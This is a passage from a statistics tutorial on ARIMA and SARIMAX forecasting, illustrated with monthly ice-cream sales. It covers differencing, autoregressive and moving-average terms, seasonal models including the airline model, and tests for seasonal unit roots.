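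A structural break can mislead the tests however long the record is. For example, the rival cut the shop's expected sales from 500 to 400 litres. That drop never fades, so it looks like a shock to a series with a unit root, even if sales otherwise fluctuate around a steady level. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that standard tests cannot reject a unit root when a series is stationary around a trend with one such break.

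Perron developed tests that allow for one break and applied them to 14 US macroeconomic series that the economists Nelson and Plosser had studied. The tests rejected a unit root in 11 of them when they allowed for a drop in level at the 1929 crash. They also rejected one in postwar quarterly output when they allowed for a slower trend after the 1973 oil shock. These results depend on choosing the break dates in advance and on treating the crash and the oil shock as outside events rather than unusually large draws from the ordinary shocks. Later tests that estimated the break date from the data gave weaker evidence against a unit root in many of the series, but stronger evidence in several.

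The shop owner knows when the rival opened, so the model can include a regressor that equals 0 before that month and 1 afterwards. If the remaining error is stationary, the series does not need differencing.

### One difference too many

Differencing a series that is already stationary adds noise. Suppose monthly sales are a constant plus white noise ε(t) with variance σ². The change from one month to the next is ε(t) − ε(t−1), which has variance 2σ², twice that of the original series. Neighbouring changes share one shock with opposite signs, so their covariance is −σ² and their autocorrelation is −0.5. Changes further apart share no shocks, so their autocorrelation is zero. The autocorrelation at lag one is negative because sales will probably fall back after an unusually good month.

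Suppose monthly sales are a constant mean plus independent shocks with a standard deviation of 20 litres. The best forecast is the mean, and its errors also have a standard deviation of 20 litres. A forecaster who differences the series and adds no other terms gets a random walk, which uses last month's sales as the forecast for this month. The standard deviation of the errors rises to about 28 litres. A second unnecessary difference would raise the variance of the series to six times that of the shocks.

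In principle, a moving-average term can correct for over-differencing. With θ₁ = −1, the model is (1 − B)y(t) = (1 − B)ε(t), and the two differences cancel. In practice, the software has to estimate θ₁ at the edge of its permitted range, where estimates are less reliable. An estimate close to −1 is a sign of over-differencing, as is a lag-one autocorrelation near −0.5 in the differenced series.

The same signs appear when a forecaster differences a series with a fixed trend. In an example from Malla and Hu, differencing a series dominated by a straight line left a lag-one autocorrelation of −0.43, while subtracting a fitted line left one of 0.06.

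Differencing a series whenever this lowers its variance leads to too many differences. For a stationary series with one autoregressive term, differencing multiplies the variance by 2(1 − φ₁), which is less than 1 whenever φ₁ is above 0.5. If φ₁ = 0.6, for example, the rule would call for differencing because the variance falls by 20%, even though the series is already stationary.

Fractional differencing is a compromise between no difference and a full one. It lets d take values such as 0.4, and (1 − B)^0.4 expands to

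1 − 0.4B − 0.12B² − 0.064B³ − …

The weights shrink slowly, which suits the long-memory series mentioned under Wold's theorem. Such a series is still stationary when d is below 0.5. Standard SARIMAX allows only whole differences, and fractional differencing may not improve forecasts much. When Malla and Hu applied it to artificial series with long memory, the average MASE was 1.00, compared with 0.98 without it.

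### Whether differencing improves forecasts

In forecasting competitions from 1979 to 1993, Box–Jenkins models were on average less accurate than simple methods such as exponential smoothing. To find out which step of the Box–Jenkins procedure was responsible, Makridakis and Hibon used the 1,001 series of the M-Competition, a large comparison of forecasting methods published in 1982. Experts in that competition had fitted Box–Jenkins models to only 111 of the series, because each took about an hour. An automatic program was about as accurate on those 111, so Makridakis and Hibon ran it on all 1,001. They changed one step at a time and compared average percentage errors for forecasts up to 18 periods ahead.

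Most changes made little difference. Removing the seasonal pattern before fitting the model helped slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant. Subtracting a fitted line instead of differencing made forecasts slightly worse at short horizons and slightly better at long ones. Always using an AR(1), AR(2) or ARMA(1,1) model on seasonally adjusted data was at least as accurate as choosing the orders by the Box–Jenkins rules.

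Damping the trend, which means forecasting less growth at each further step, helped consistently. If sales last rose by 10 litres and the damping factor is 0.8, the next forecast increases are 8, 6.4 and 5.1 litres. The total increase after a year is about 37 litres, instead of 120 without damping. Makridakis and Hibon tried four ways of flattening or damping the trend, and all four gave more accurate forecasts than differencing. With these trends, ARMA models became slightly more accurate than the simple methods that had previously outperformed them. Makridakis and Hibon concluded that the main weakness of the Box–Jenkins method was how it makes the mean stationary.

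Their evidence is stronger against extending trends unchanged than against differencing. One of the four successful alternatives was simple exponential smoothing, which gives the same forecasts as ARIMA(0,1,1), a model with one difference. An ARIMA(1,1,0) model without a constant also damps the trend when φ₁ is positive, because each forecast change is φ₁ times the one before. A forecaster can therefore apply their finding in SARIMAX by leaving out the constant or adding an autoregressive term.

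In later work, Diebold and Kilian also advise against routine differencing, but their simulations show that it can help in short, persistent series. Differencing also helps after a break, because the forecasts start from the latest level instead of returning to an average that includes the earlier years.

Malla and Hu compared ten treatments, including differencing, on 18 kinds of artificial series with five forecasting models. Differencing every series first raised the average MASE from 1.98 to 2.07, while subtracting a fitted line lowered it to 1.81. However, most of the models could already handle trends. Their ARIMA model had fixed orders of (2,1,2), which already include one difference, so differencing beforehand added a second. The experiment is therefore better evidence about adding an extra difference than about using the first. On series with fixed trends, differencing did lower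 the average MASE, from 2.79 to 2.08, but subtracting a line lowered it further, to 1.95.

Malla and Hu also compared ways of choosing the treatment. Always differencing did worst, a rule based on ADF and KPSS tests reached 1.79, and picking the treatment that forecast best on held-out data reached 1.51. The last figure may be too favorable, because the held-out weeks seem to overlap with those used for the final scoring. They also warn that the approach is unreliable for a single short series.

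Results on real data are similar. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models* (Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz, 2026) tested 11 forecasting methods on about 29,000 series from M4, a later competition in the same line. The ARIMA model, which can difference internally, had an average MASE of 2.35 on the raw data. Taking a first difference beforehand lowered this to 2.23, but adding a seasonal difference to every series, seasonal or not, raised it to 2.44. A plain linear regression, which does no differencing of its own, improved much more with the first difference, from 2.87 to 2.27.

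## Autoregressive and moving-average terms

Differencing removes a trend, but the resulting changes are usually still correlated from one month to the next. The autoregressive and moving-average terms describe that correlation through their coefficients, φ and θ. In the full model, these terms apply to the error n(t) after differencing. To keep the formulas below short, we assume no regressors and no differencing, so n(t) is the series minus its mean μ.

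### Regression on past values

An autoregressive model of order p, or AR(p), regresses the series on its own last p values:

y(t) − μ = φ₁(y(t−1) − μ) + … + φ_p(y(t−p) − μ) + ε(t)

Suppose the shop sells an average of 10 litres of pistachio a week and sold 15 last week. In an AR(1) model with φ₁ = 0.8, the forecast keeps 80% of the 5-litre gap between last week's sales and the mean, so this week's forecast is 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 litres. For the following week, the forecaster puts 14 into the same equation and sets the unknown shock to zero, which gives 13.2, and the week after that comes to 12.56. If φ₁ were −0.8, the three forecasts would alternate below and above the mean, at 6, 13.2 and 7.44 litres.

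The effect of a shock fades at the same rate as the gap. Its half-life, the time until half of it is left, is log 0.5 / log φ₁, or about 3.1 weeks when φ₁ is 0.8. Nau (2014), in *Introduction to ARIMA models*, compares this to a restoring force that pulls the series back to its mean, slowly if φ₁ is near 1 and quickly if it is near 0. The half-life grows much faster as φ₁ approaches 1. Raising φ₁ from 0.2 to 0.6 adds about one week, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds about 55 weeks.

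### Dependence on past shocks

A moving-average model of order q, or MA(q), uses the last q shocks instead:

y(t) = μ + ε(t) + θ₁ε(t−1) + … + θ_q ε(t−q)

Suppose the forecast for last week was 11 litres of pistachio and the shop sold 13, so the shock was +2. With a mean of 10 and θ₁ = 0.8, this week's forecast is 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6. The forecast for next week and every later week is 10, because an MA(1) model uses only the shock from one week before, and that shock has not happened yet.

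The same coefficient therefore means different things in the two models. The table traces a single shock of 10 litres, such as one caused by a busload of tourists.

| Extra litres, by weeks after the shock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total over all weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ₁ = 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 50 |
| MA(1), θ₁ = 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Hamaker and Berkhout (2025), in *Moving-average models*, describe a researcher who studies one heavy drinker's daily alcohol consumption. The researcher has no measurements of stress, so he treats each day's shock as the total of that day's stress factors. A positive θ₁ then means yesterday's stress still raises consumption today. But a shock contains everything the model did not predict, including parties and measurement errors, so calling it stress is the researcher's assumption.

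The name "moving average" also refers to a common way of smoothing data. If sales over three months are 410, 520 and 600 litres, their three-month moving average is 510 litres. That calculation averages observed values, using positive weights that add up to 1. An MA model instead applies weights to unobserved shocks, and, as *ARMA Models* points out, those weights can be negative.

### Which coefficients make the series stationary

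An AR(1) model is stationary only for some values of φ₁. To find them, replace y(t−1) with its own equation, then do the same for y(t−2), and so on. After k − 1 replacements,

y(t) − μ = ε(t) + φ₁ε(t−1) + … + φ₁^(k−1) ε(t−k+1) + φ₁^k (y(t−k) − μ)

If φ₁ is between −1 and 1, the last term shrinks to zero as k grows. The series is then a sum of past shocks with fading weights, and its variance is

σ²(1 + φ₁² + φ₁⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − φ₁²)

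which is the same at every t. If φ₁ is 1, the weights never fade and the series is a random walk. If φ₁ is 1.1, gaps grow: 5 litres above the mean becomes about 16 after twelve weeks and 49 after twenty-four.

*Autoregressive Models* shows that the AR(1) equation also has a stationary solution when φ₁ is above 1. In that solution, today's value depends on future shocks, so forecasters cannot use it. They lose little by excluding it, because with normally distributed shocks it behaves exactly like an ordinary AR(1) series with coefficient 1/φ₁.

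For AR(p), replace B in φ(B) with a number z and solve

1 − φ₁z − φ₂z² − … − φ_p z^p = 0

The series is stationary, and depends only on present and past shocks, if every root of the AR polynomial has an absolute value greater than 1. For AR(1) the root is 1/φ₁, so φ₁ = 0.8 gives 1.25. A root of exactly 1 is the unit root that differencing removes. The rule works because the polynomial splits into factors 1 − z/r, one for each root r. Each factor acts like an AR(1) model with coefficient 1/r, in which the effect of a shock fades only if r has an absolute value greater than 1.

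With two autoregressive terms, the rule amounts to three conditions: φ₁ + φ₂ < 1, φ₂ − φ₁ < 1 and φ₂ > −1. Checking each coefficient separately can therefore mislead. The series is stationary with φ₁ = 1.5 and φ₂ = −0.75, even though φ₁ is above 1, but not with φ₁ = 0.6 and φ₂ = 0.5, because they add up to 1.1.

### Complex roots and cycles

The roots of an AR(2) model are complex numbers when φ₁² + 4φ₂ is negative. Each complex root has a size, which determines how fast the effect of a shock fades, and an angle, which determines how long a cycle lasts.

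With φ₁ = 1.5 and φ₂ = −0.75, an example from *Autoregressive Models*, the roots are 1 ± 0.577i. Their size is 1.155, so the swings shrink by a factor of 1/1.155, or 0.866, at each step. Their angle is 30 degrees, so a full turn of 360 degrees takes 12 steps. If monthly sales followed this model, a shock of 20 litres would have these effects:

| Months after the shock | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
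|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in litres | 20 | 30 | 11.3 | −8.4 | −12.7 | −4.7 | 3.6 |

Changing φ₂ from −0.75 to −0.55 makes both roots real, and the effect then fades without falling below zero. A modest error in one estimate can therefore determine whether the model contains a cycle.

New shocks keep the cycle going but also shift its timing. In the series Yule built from dice throws, the equation had a period of exactly 10 steps, but single waves lasted from 8.57 to 11.29 steps. This kind of cycle suits sunspots or animal populations better than ice-cream sales, which peak every summer and need seasonal terms.

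Yule's first sunspot equation, which had no damping, gave a period of 10.08 years, although astronomers put it at just over 11. Yule suspected that errors in the sunspot counts caused the gap. Such errors weaken the correlation between neighbouring years, which lowers the estimated coefficient and makes the cycle look shorter. The later AR(2) coefficients, 1.34 and −0.66, imply a period of about 10.6 years. They also imply damping so strong that, without new shocks, the swings would shrink to about a tenth of their size within one cycle.

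### Recovering the shocks

An MA model is always stationary, because each value is a sum of a fixed number of shocks with fixed weights. Its difficulty is that forecasts require the latest shocks, which nobody observes. For MA(1), rearranging the equation gives

ε(t) = y(t) − μ − θ₁ε(t−1)

so each shock follows from the one before. The calculation has to start somewhere, and a simple choice is to set the shock before the first observation to zero. Suppose this guess is wrong by 5 litres. Each step multiplies the error by −θ₁. With θ₁ = 0.8, the error is down to 0.3 litres after twelve weeks. With θ₁ = 1.25, it has grown to 73 litres and the calculated shocks are useless.

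A model is invertible if past data determine its shocks in this way. MA(1) is invertible if θ₁ is between −1 and 1. For MA(q), all roots of θ(z) must have an absolute value greater than 1, the same rule as for φ(z). Differencing the data once more than necessary can make θ₁ exactly −1, in which case an error in the starting shock never fades.

Requiring invertibility also rules out one of two values of θ₁ that produce the same autocorrelations. The lag-one autocorrelation of an MA(1) series is θ₁/(1 + θ₁²), and Hamaker and Berkhout show that θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₁ = 2 both give 0.4. If the shocks have a variance of 4 in the first case and 1 in the second, the two series also have the same variance, so they can't be distinguished by their means, variances or autocorrelations. Software reports the invertible value, 0.5.

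This convention does not harm forecasts, but it can mislead someone who reads θ₁ as a causal effect. Suppose the shop's unrecorded advertising immediately brings in a few customers, and twice as many a month later. The true θ₁ is 2, but the software will report 0.5, as if most of the effect came immediately.

### Why a model might need both kinds of term

The repeated substitution above turned an AR(1) model into an MA model with infinitely many terms. An invertible MA(1) model can likewise become an infinite autoregression:

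y(t) − μ = θ₁(y(t−1) − μ) − θ₁²(y(t−2) − μ) + θ₁³(y(t−3) − μ) − … + ε(t)

With θ₁ = 0.8, the autoregressive coefficients are 0.8, −0.64, 0.51, −0.41 and so on, and they stay above 0.05 in size up to lag 13. A purely autoregressive model would therefore need about 13 coefficients to approximate the effect of one moving-average coefficient. Six years of monthly sales is too little data to estimate that many coefficients well.

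Mixing the two kinds saves parameters when a shock fades at more than one speed. In an ARMA(1,1) model, the effects of a shock of size 1 are

1, φ₁ + θ₁, φ₁(φ₁ + θ₁), φ₁²(φ₁ + θ₁), …

If φ₁ = 0.9 and θ₁ = −0.5, a street festival that adds 20 litres this month adds 8 next month, then 7.2, then 6.5. Most of the new customers never return, but those who do stop coming only gradually. An AR(1) model cannot describe this, because if it leaves 40% of the effect after one month, it leaves only 16% after two. The textbook chapter *Linear Stationary Models* gives the small number of parameters as the reason for using ARMA models. A theorem in course slides from Northeastern University (2023) guarantees that some ARMA model matches the autocovariances of any stationary series up to any chosen lag, though it doesn't limit how many parameters that model needs.

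Forecasters disagree about how often models of real data need both autoregressive and moving-average terms. Ionides (2026), in *Modeling and Analysis of Time Series Data*, writes that mixed models often fit better than pure ones, whereas Nau says that one type of term is usually enough. Both rely on experience rather than on a comparison of forecasts. Part of the disagreement may come from differencing, which Nau treats as a third way to deal with autocorrelation. In one of Nau's examples, the model needs one or two autoregressive terms if the series is differenced once, but a single moving-average term if it is differenced twice. The same data can thus support quite different coefficients, depending on how many times the series is differenced.

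### Autocorrelation patterns

The Box–Jenkins procedure uses two sets of correlations to choose p and q. The autocorrelation function (ACF) gives the autocorrelation at each lag. The partial autocorrelation function (PACF) gives the correlation that remains at each lag after a linear regression accounts for the values in between. At lag k, the PACF equals the last coefficient in an AR(k) regression.

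In an AR(1) series of weekly sales, sales two weeks ago affect this week's sales only through last week's, so the partial autocorrelation at lag 2 is zero, while the ordinary autocorrelation is φ₁². In an MA(1) series, neighbouring values share one shock and values further apart share none, as with Slutzky's overlapping sums of lottery digits. Its autocorrelations are therefore zero after lag 1. Its partial autocorrelations shrink gradually because the equivalent autoregression has infinitely many terms.

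| Model | ACF at lags 1, 2, 3 | PACF at lags 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ₁ = 0.8 | 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 | 0.80, 0, 0 |
| MA(1), θ₁ = 0.8 | 0.49, 0, 0 | 0.49, −0.31, 0.22 |
| ARMA(1,1), φ₁ = 0.9, θ₁ = −0.5 | 0.63, 0.57, 0.51 | 0.63, 0.28, 0.14 |

In general, the PACF of an AR(p) series is zero after lag p, and the ACF of an MA(q) series is zero after lag q. In a mixed model, neither function drops to zero after a fixed lag.

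The table also shows that θ₁ is not a correlation. The lag-one autocorrelation of an MA(1) series cannot exceed 0.5, whatever θ₁ is, so a series whose true lag-one autocorrelation is 0.8 needs some other model. An estimate from a sample can exceed 0.5, however. Hamaker and Berkhout simulated a series with θ₁ = 0.9, whose true autocorrelation is 0.497, and got an estimate of 0.574.

On short records these patterns are hard to recognise. With 72 months of data, estimates within about ±0.24 of zero could easily be chance. The mixed model in the table has partial autocorrelations of 0.63, 0.28 and 0.14, so a forecaster who saw exactly these values would probably take it for an AR(2). The textbook chapter *ARIMA Models* warns that the plots cannot identify the orders of mixed models, and that nobody knows beforehand whether a series is purely autoregressive or purely moving-average. Forecasters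 now mostly use software to compare candidate models instead.

### Exponential smoothing and the meaning of θ

The match between ARIMA(0,1,1) and simple exponential smoothing gives the moving-average coefficient its plainest meaning. Without a constant, the model is

y(t) = y(t−1) + ε(t) + θ₁ε(t−1)

Let f(t) be the forecast for month t, made one month before. At the end of month t, next month's shock is unknown, so the new forecast is f(t+1) = y(t) + θ₁ε(t). The latest shock is the latest forecast error, y(t) − f(t). Substituting it gives

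f(t+1) = (1 + θ₁)y(t) − θ₁f(t)

This is exponential smoothing with α = 1 + θ₁. The new forecast is a weighted average of the latest sales and the old forecast, which was itself such an average. With θ₁ = −0.7, the weights on past sales are therefore 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and so on.

The same equation can also be written as

f(t+1) = f(t) + (1 + θ₁)ε(t)

Suppose θ₁ is −0.7, the forecast was 500 litres and the shop sold 520. The forecast for every later month then rises by 30% of the 20-litre shock, to 506. So 1 + θ₁ is the share of a shock that lasts, and the rest, −θ₁, disappears after one month. If θ₁ is 0, the whole shock lasts and the series is a random walk. If θ₁ is close to −1, almost none of the shock lasts and the forecasts hardly change.

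This reading applies only when d = 1. In an MA(1) model without differencing, θ₁ = −0.7 means that a shock of +20 litres lowers next month's forecast by 14 litres and then has no further effect. Interpreting the coefficient therefore requires knowing the order of differencing.

### Terms that cancel

Suppose the software fits an ARMA(1,1) model to the shop's sales and reports φ₁ = 0.5 and θ₁ = −0.5. It would be natural to conclude that half of any unusual sales carry over to the next month. But in backshift notation the model is

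(1 − 0.5B)(y(t) − μ) = (1 − 0.5B)ε(t)

The same factor appears on both sides of the equation and cancels, which leaves y(t) − μ = ε(t). Sales are white noise around a mean, so last month's figure does not help predict this month's. The autoregressive term adds half of last month's shock to the forecast, and the moving-average term subtracts the same amount.

The same happens whenever θ₁ = −φ₁. The (φ₁, θ₁) pairs (0.5, −0.5), (0.9, −0.9) and (0, 0) all describe the same series, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the sales really are white noise, the estimates can fall almost anywhere along this line, and their standard errors are unreliable. Textbooks therefore require that φ(B) and θ(B) have no common factor.

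With more terms, a common factor is harder to spot. Ionides gives this example for a series with mean zero:

y(t) = (5/6)y(t−1) − (1/6)y(t−2) + ε(t) − ε(t−1) + (1/4)ε(t−2)

Both sides contain the factor 1 − 0.5B, and cancelling it leaves

y(t) = (1/3)y(t−1) + ε(t) − (1/2)ε(t−1)

The first autoregressive coefficient drops from 0.83 to 0.33, although the forecasts are identical. The coefficient can also rise. In an example from Queen Mary University of London, a model has autoregressive coefficients of 0.4 and 0.45, and cancelling the common factor 1 + 0.5B leaves a single autoregressive coefficient of 0.9.

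Estimates from real data rarely cancel exactly, but they can come close. With φ₁ = 0.9 and θ₁ = −0.8, a shock of 20 litres adds only 2 litres to the next month's forecast, then 1.8, then 1.6. The lag-one autocorrelation is 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero in six years of monthly data. The coefficients might reflect a weak but persistent effect, or no effect. The forecaster can remove one term of each kind and check whether the forecasts get worse.

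## Seasonal terms

The seasonal terms link each month to the same month in earlier years, whereas the autoregressive and moving-average terms described so far link it to the few months before it.

### Seasonal differences

For monthly data, the seasonal difference 1 − B^12 subtracts the value from the same month a year earlier. If the shop sold 600 litres last July and 630 this July, the seasonal difference is 30. A series that repeats the same twelve values every year becomes all zeros, as Florida State University's *Seasonal Differencing* notes. The first twelve months have no earlier value to subtract, so a six-year record shrinks from 72 values to 60.

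Seasonal differencing also removes a straight-line trend. Sales that grow by 2 litres a month are 24 litres higher than a year earlier in every month, so the seasonal difference is constant. The reason is that it contains an ordinary difference:

1 − B^12 = (1 − B)(1 + B + B² + … + B^11)

Penn State advises taking the seasonal difference first and adding an ordinary one only if a trend remains. Taking both gives

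(1 − B)(1 − B^12)y(t) = [y(t) − y(t−1)] − [y(t−12) − y(t−13)]

If sales rose by 80 litres from June to July last year and by 95 this year, the result is 15.

It is often hard to decide whether a model needs an ordinary difference as well as a seasonal one. The textbook section *Seasonal ARIMA models* fits 14 models to monthly sales of a group of drugs in Australia and tests them on the last two years of data. The best model with only a seasonal difference had a root mean squared error of 0.0622, and the best with both differences had 0.0632.

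### Seasonal autoregressive and moving-average terms

With one seasonal autoregressive term and nothing else, the model is

y(t) − μ = Φ₁(y(t−12) − μ) + ε(t)

Each calendar month then behaves like a separate AR(1) series that moves one step a year. With one seasonal moving-average term, the model is

y(t) = μ + ε(t) + Θ₁ε(t−12)

Suppose a heatwave adds 50 litres to July's sales. If Φ₁ is 0.6, the first model adds 30 litres to the forecast for next July, 18 to the July after and 10.8 to the one after that. If Θ₁ is 0.6, the second model adds 30 litres next July and nothing later. Neither model changes the forecast for August, so forecasters usually combine seasonal terms with ordinary ones.

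### Why the ordinary and seasonal parts multiply

The product in the SARIMAX equation comes from applying two simple models in turn. Suppose a forecaster first describes only the link between years:

(1 − B^12)y(t) = (1 + Θ₁B^12)a(t)

The remainder a(t) is not white noise, because whatever lifted sales in June probably lifted them in July too. A second model describes this link between months:

(1 − B)a(t) = (1 + θ₁B)ε(t)

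Applying 1 − B to both sides of the first equation and substituting the second gives

(1 − B)(1 − B^12)y(t) = (1 + θ₁B)(1 + Θ₁B^12)ε(t)

The right-hand side multiplies out to

ε(t) + θ₁ε(t−1) + Θ₁ε(t−12) + θ₁Θ₁ε(t−13)

A general moving-average model reaching back 13 months has 13 coefficients. The multiplicative seasonal model has two free coefficients, at lags 1 and 12, and the coefficient at lag 13 is their product. The manual for the statistics package Stata also describes an additive version, which has coefficients at lags 1 and 12 but none at lag 13.

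Franses (1991), in *Seasonality, non-stationarity and the forecasting of monthly time series*, estimated all three coefficients freely on three logged series, so the estimates can be used to check the restriction.

| Series | Lag 1 | Lag 12 | Lag 13 | Product of lags 1 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | −0.338 | −0.715 | 0.322 | 0.242 |
| Dutch industrial production | −0.436 | −0.571 | 0.363 | 0.249 |
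| Dutch car registrations | −0.337 | −0.733 | 0.359 | 0.247 |

The free estimates at lag 13 are all larger than the product, but by no more than about 1.5 standard errors. They are at least three standard errors from zero, the value in the additive version, so the multiplicative version is the better approximation for these series.

The word "multiplicative" is easy to misread here because it can also describe seasonal swings that grow in proportion to the level of the series. Taking logarithms stabilizes the size of those swings, but whether to multiply the polynomials is a separate choice.

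### The airline model

The best-known seasonal model, (0,1,1)(0,1,1)12, is called the airline model because Box and Jenkins used it to describe monthly counts of international airline passengers from January 1949 to December 1960. The summer peaks grow as the total rises, so the model uses the logarithms of the counts. Taking one ordinary and one seasonal difference reduces the 144 monthly values to 131.

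Stata, SAS and Stoffer's *ARIMA Models in R* all give estimates for this series. The table converts the SAS results to the plus-sign convention.

| Source | θ₁ | Standard error | Θ₁ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stata | −0.402 | 0.073 | −0.557 | 0.096 |
| SAS | −0.402 | 0.080 | −0.557 | 0.084 |
| Stoffer | −0.402 | 0.090 | −0.557 | 0.073 |

The coefficients agree to three decimals. The standard errors differ because programs approximate them in different ways. When Stoffer added an autoregressive term, its coefficient was 0.20 with a standard error of 0.25, and θ₁ moved to −0.58 with a standard error more than twice as large as before. This is the near-cancellation that can occur when a model has more terms than it needs.

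The coefficient at lag 13 is (−0.402) × (−0.557) = 0.224. With y(t) as the logarithm of passenger numbers, the full equation is

y(t) = y(t−1) + y(t−12) − y(t−13) + ε(t) − 0.402ε(t−1) − 0.557ε(t−12) + 0.224ε(t−13)

A forecast for August made at the end of July assumes that August's shock will be zero. It starts from this July's figure, adds last year's change from July to August, and corrects for three past shocks. Suppose passenger numbers fell by 3% from July to August last year, this July came in 5% above its forecast, and last August came in 4% above its forecast. If last July's shock was zero, the corrections are −0.402 × 5 = −2.0% and −0.557 × 4 = −2.2%. The forecast for August is therefore about 7% below July. Both corrections are negative because the model treats part of each positive shock as temporary.

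The shocks have a standard deviation of 0.037, so a typical forecast one month ahead is wrong by about 4%.

### How fast the forecasts change

As in exponential smoothing, 1 + θ₁ is the share of a shock that carries over to the following months, here 0.60. The seasonal counterpart, 1 + Θ₁, is the extra share that the model adds to the forecast for the same month next year, here 0.44. The table shows the effect of a July in which passenger numbers were 10% above forecast.

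| Month being forecast | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|
| Each month from August to next June | +6.0% |
| Next July | +10.4% |
| Each of the eleven months after that | +8.6% |
| The July after next | +13.1% |

The changes keep growing because the model takes two differences. One surprising July raises the forecast growth rate by about 2.7 percentage points a year (0.60 × 0.44 × 10%), and no later term lowers it again. Later surprises can offset it, but a forecast several years ahead depends heavily on the last year or two of data.

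If Θ₁ were 0, the model would use last year's seasonal pattern with no averaging over earlier years. If it were close to −1, the pattern would hardly change. The estimates for two natural series are closer to −1 than the estimate for the airline data. For carbon dioxide measured at Alert in northern Canada, the textbook chapter *Seasonal Models* reports an estimate equivalent to Θ₁ = −0.82, so 18% of a surprise goes into the pattern. For 600 months of Colorado River flow, Penn State reports −0.88, or 12%. It makes sense that the seasonal patterns of plant growth and snowmelt would change less than that of air travel in the 1950s.

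With a single Θ₁, the model updates every part of the seasonal pattern at the same speed, whether that part is a broad summer peak or a small bump every quarter. *New ARIMA Models for Seasonal Time Series*, by Aston, Findley and colleagues, relaxes this restriction by giving some seasonal cycles one coefficient and the rest another.

### Fixed, fading and drifting patterns

Seasonal patterns can behave in three ways, which lead to different long-range forecasts:

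- A fixed pattern gives each month its own permanent mean. Monthly dummies, which are regressors that equal 1 in one month of the year and 0 in the others, can describe it.
- A fading pattern comes from a seasonal autoregressive term with Φ₁ between 0 and 1. A high July makes the next few Julys likely to be high, but the effect dies out.
- A drifting pattern has a seasonal unit root, so shocks to July change all later Julys permanently. Over many years, the peak could move from July to another month.

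Suppose the shop sold 600 litres last July, against a July average of 570 and an average of 400 over all months. Let Φ₁ be 0.8 in the fading case and let the drifting case be a seasonal random walk, y(t) = y(t−12) + ε(t). With normally distributed shocks that have a standard deviation of 20 litres, and with known coefficients, the July forecasts and 95% intervals are:

| Pattern | Next July | In 3 years | In 10 years |
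|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 570 ± 39 | 570 ± 39 | 570 ± 39 |
| Fading | 560 ± 39 | 502 ± 56 | 421 ± 65 |
| Drifting | 600 ± 39 | 600 ± 68 | 600 ± 124 |

With a seasonal autoregressive term alone, the forecast seasonal pattern fades over time, which makes no sense for ice cream sales because summer will still be warmer than winter in ten years. The term is more useful alongside monthly dummies, where it describes only how an unusual July affects later ones. Choosing between a fixed seasonal pattern and a drifting one is harder, and the choice determines whether the model needs a seasonal difference. Using both dummies and a seasonal difference is pointless because the differencing turns every monthly dummy into zeros.

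If the pattern really is fixed, a seasonal difference is one difference too many, and the best value of Θ₁ becomes −1.

### Choosing the number of seasonal differences

Several tests address the choice between D = 0 and D = 1, but they start from different null hypotheses.

| Method | Null hypothesis or rule | Result that favours D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OCSB test | The series has a seasonal unit root | Not rejected |
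| HEGY test | The series has unit roots at the seasonal cycles | Not rejected |
| Canova–Hansen test | The seasonal pattern is stable | Rejected |
| Seasonal strength | No null hypothesis | Strength above 0.64 |

The OCSB test is named after Osborn, Chui, Smith and Birchenhall, and the HEGY test after Hylleberg, Engle, Granger and Yoo. The HEGY test uses the twelve roots of the polynomial 1 − B^12, all of which have size 1. One is the ordinary unit root, and the other eleven belong to cycles lasting 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2 months. Taking a seasonal difference assumes that the series has all twelve roots, whereas the test checks the cycles separately or together. Hylleberg and colleagues designed it for quarterly data, and Franses used a monthly extension.

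Franses investigated why Box and Jenkins's 36 monthly airline forecasts were all too high. On the first nine years of the passenger series, the joint test for the complex unit roots gave a statistic of 15.3, far above the 5% critical value of 4.45. The test for the ordinary unit root did not reject that root. Franses concluded that the series needed one ordinary difference and monthly dummies, with no seasonal difference, and forecast the last three years both with the dummies and with the seasonal difference. The errors below are root mean squared errors in logarithms.

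| Series | Both differences | One difference and dummies |
|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Dutch industrial production | 0.051 | 0.044 |
| Dutch car registrations | 0.280 | 0.148 |

Seasonal dummies nearly halved the error for car registrations but barely helped with the airline series. With dummies, 32 of the 36 airline forecasts were still too high, so the seasonal difference was not the main cause. Franses also simulated series with fixed seasonal patterns and fitted the doubly differenced model to them. In about two-thirds of the runs, the model passed a standard residual check at the 10% level, although its forecasts tended to be too high or too low for months at a time. Passing such a check is therefore weak evidence that the seasonal difference was necessary.

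By contrast, Canova and Hansen (1995), in *Are Seasonal Patterns Constant over Time?*, applied their test to three sets of seasonal variables and found non-stationary patterns in most cases. The two papers tested different series and started from opposite null hypotheses, so both could be right. Bryson and Cornwall (2026), in *The Seasons They Are A-Changin’*, count more than a dozen definitions of seasonality in the literature and note that a series can be seasonal according to one test but not another.

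R's standard forecasting package sidesteps the dispute. By default, it measures how much of the series is seasonal. It splits the data into a trend, a seasonal part and a remainder, then calculates

strength = 1 − variance of remainder / variance of (seasonal part + remainder)

If the remainder has a variance of 200 and the sum of the seasonal component and the remainder has a variance of 1,000, the seasonal strength is 0.8. This is above the threshold of 0.64, so the package takes a seasonal difference. Hyndman, Razbash and O'Hara-Wild chose this threshold because it gave automatic ARIMA the lowest MASE on data from the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions (*Number of differences required for a seasonally stationary series*). By default, the package takes at most one seasonal difference.

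This rule is meant to produce accurate forecasts and does not test for a unit root. Even a fixed seasonal pattern has a strength close to 1 when there is little noise, so the package would difference the series. D = 1 in the output therefore does not show that the seasonal pattern drifts.

### Short records and long or overlapping cycles

Estimating seasonal terms requires several full cycles of data. Six years of monthly sales contain 72 observations but only six Julys, which give five year-on-year changes for that month. Two years of data give only one such change per month, which makes it almost impossible to distinguish a lasting shift in the seasonal pattern from a one-off fluctuation.

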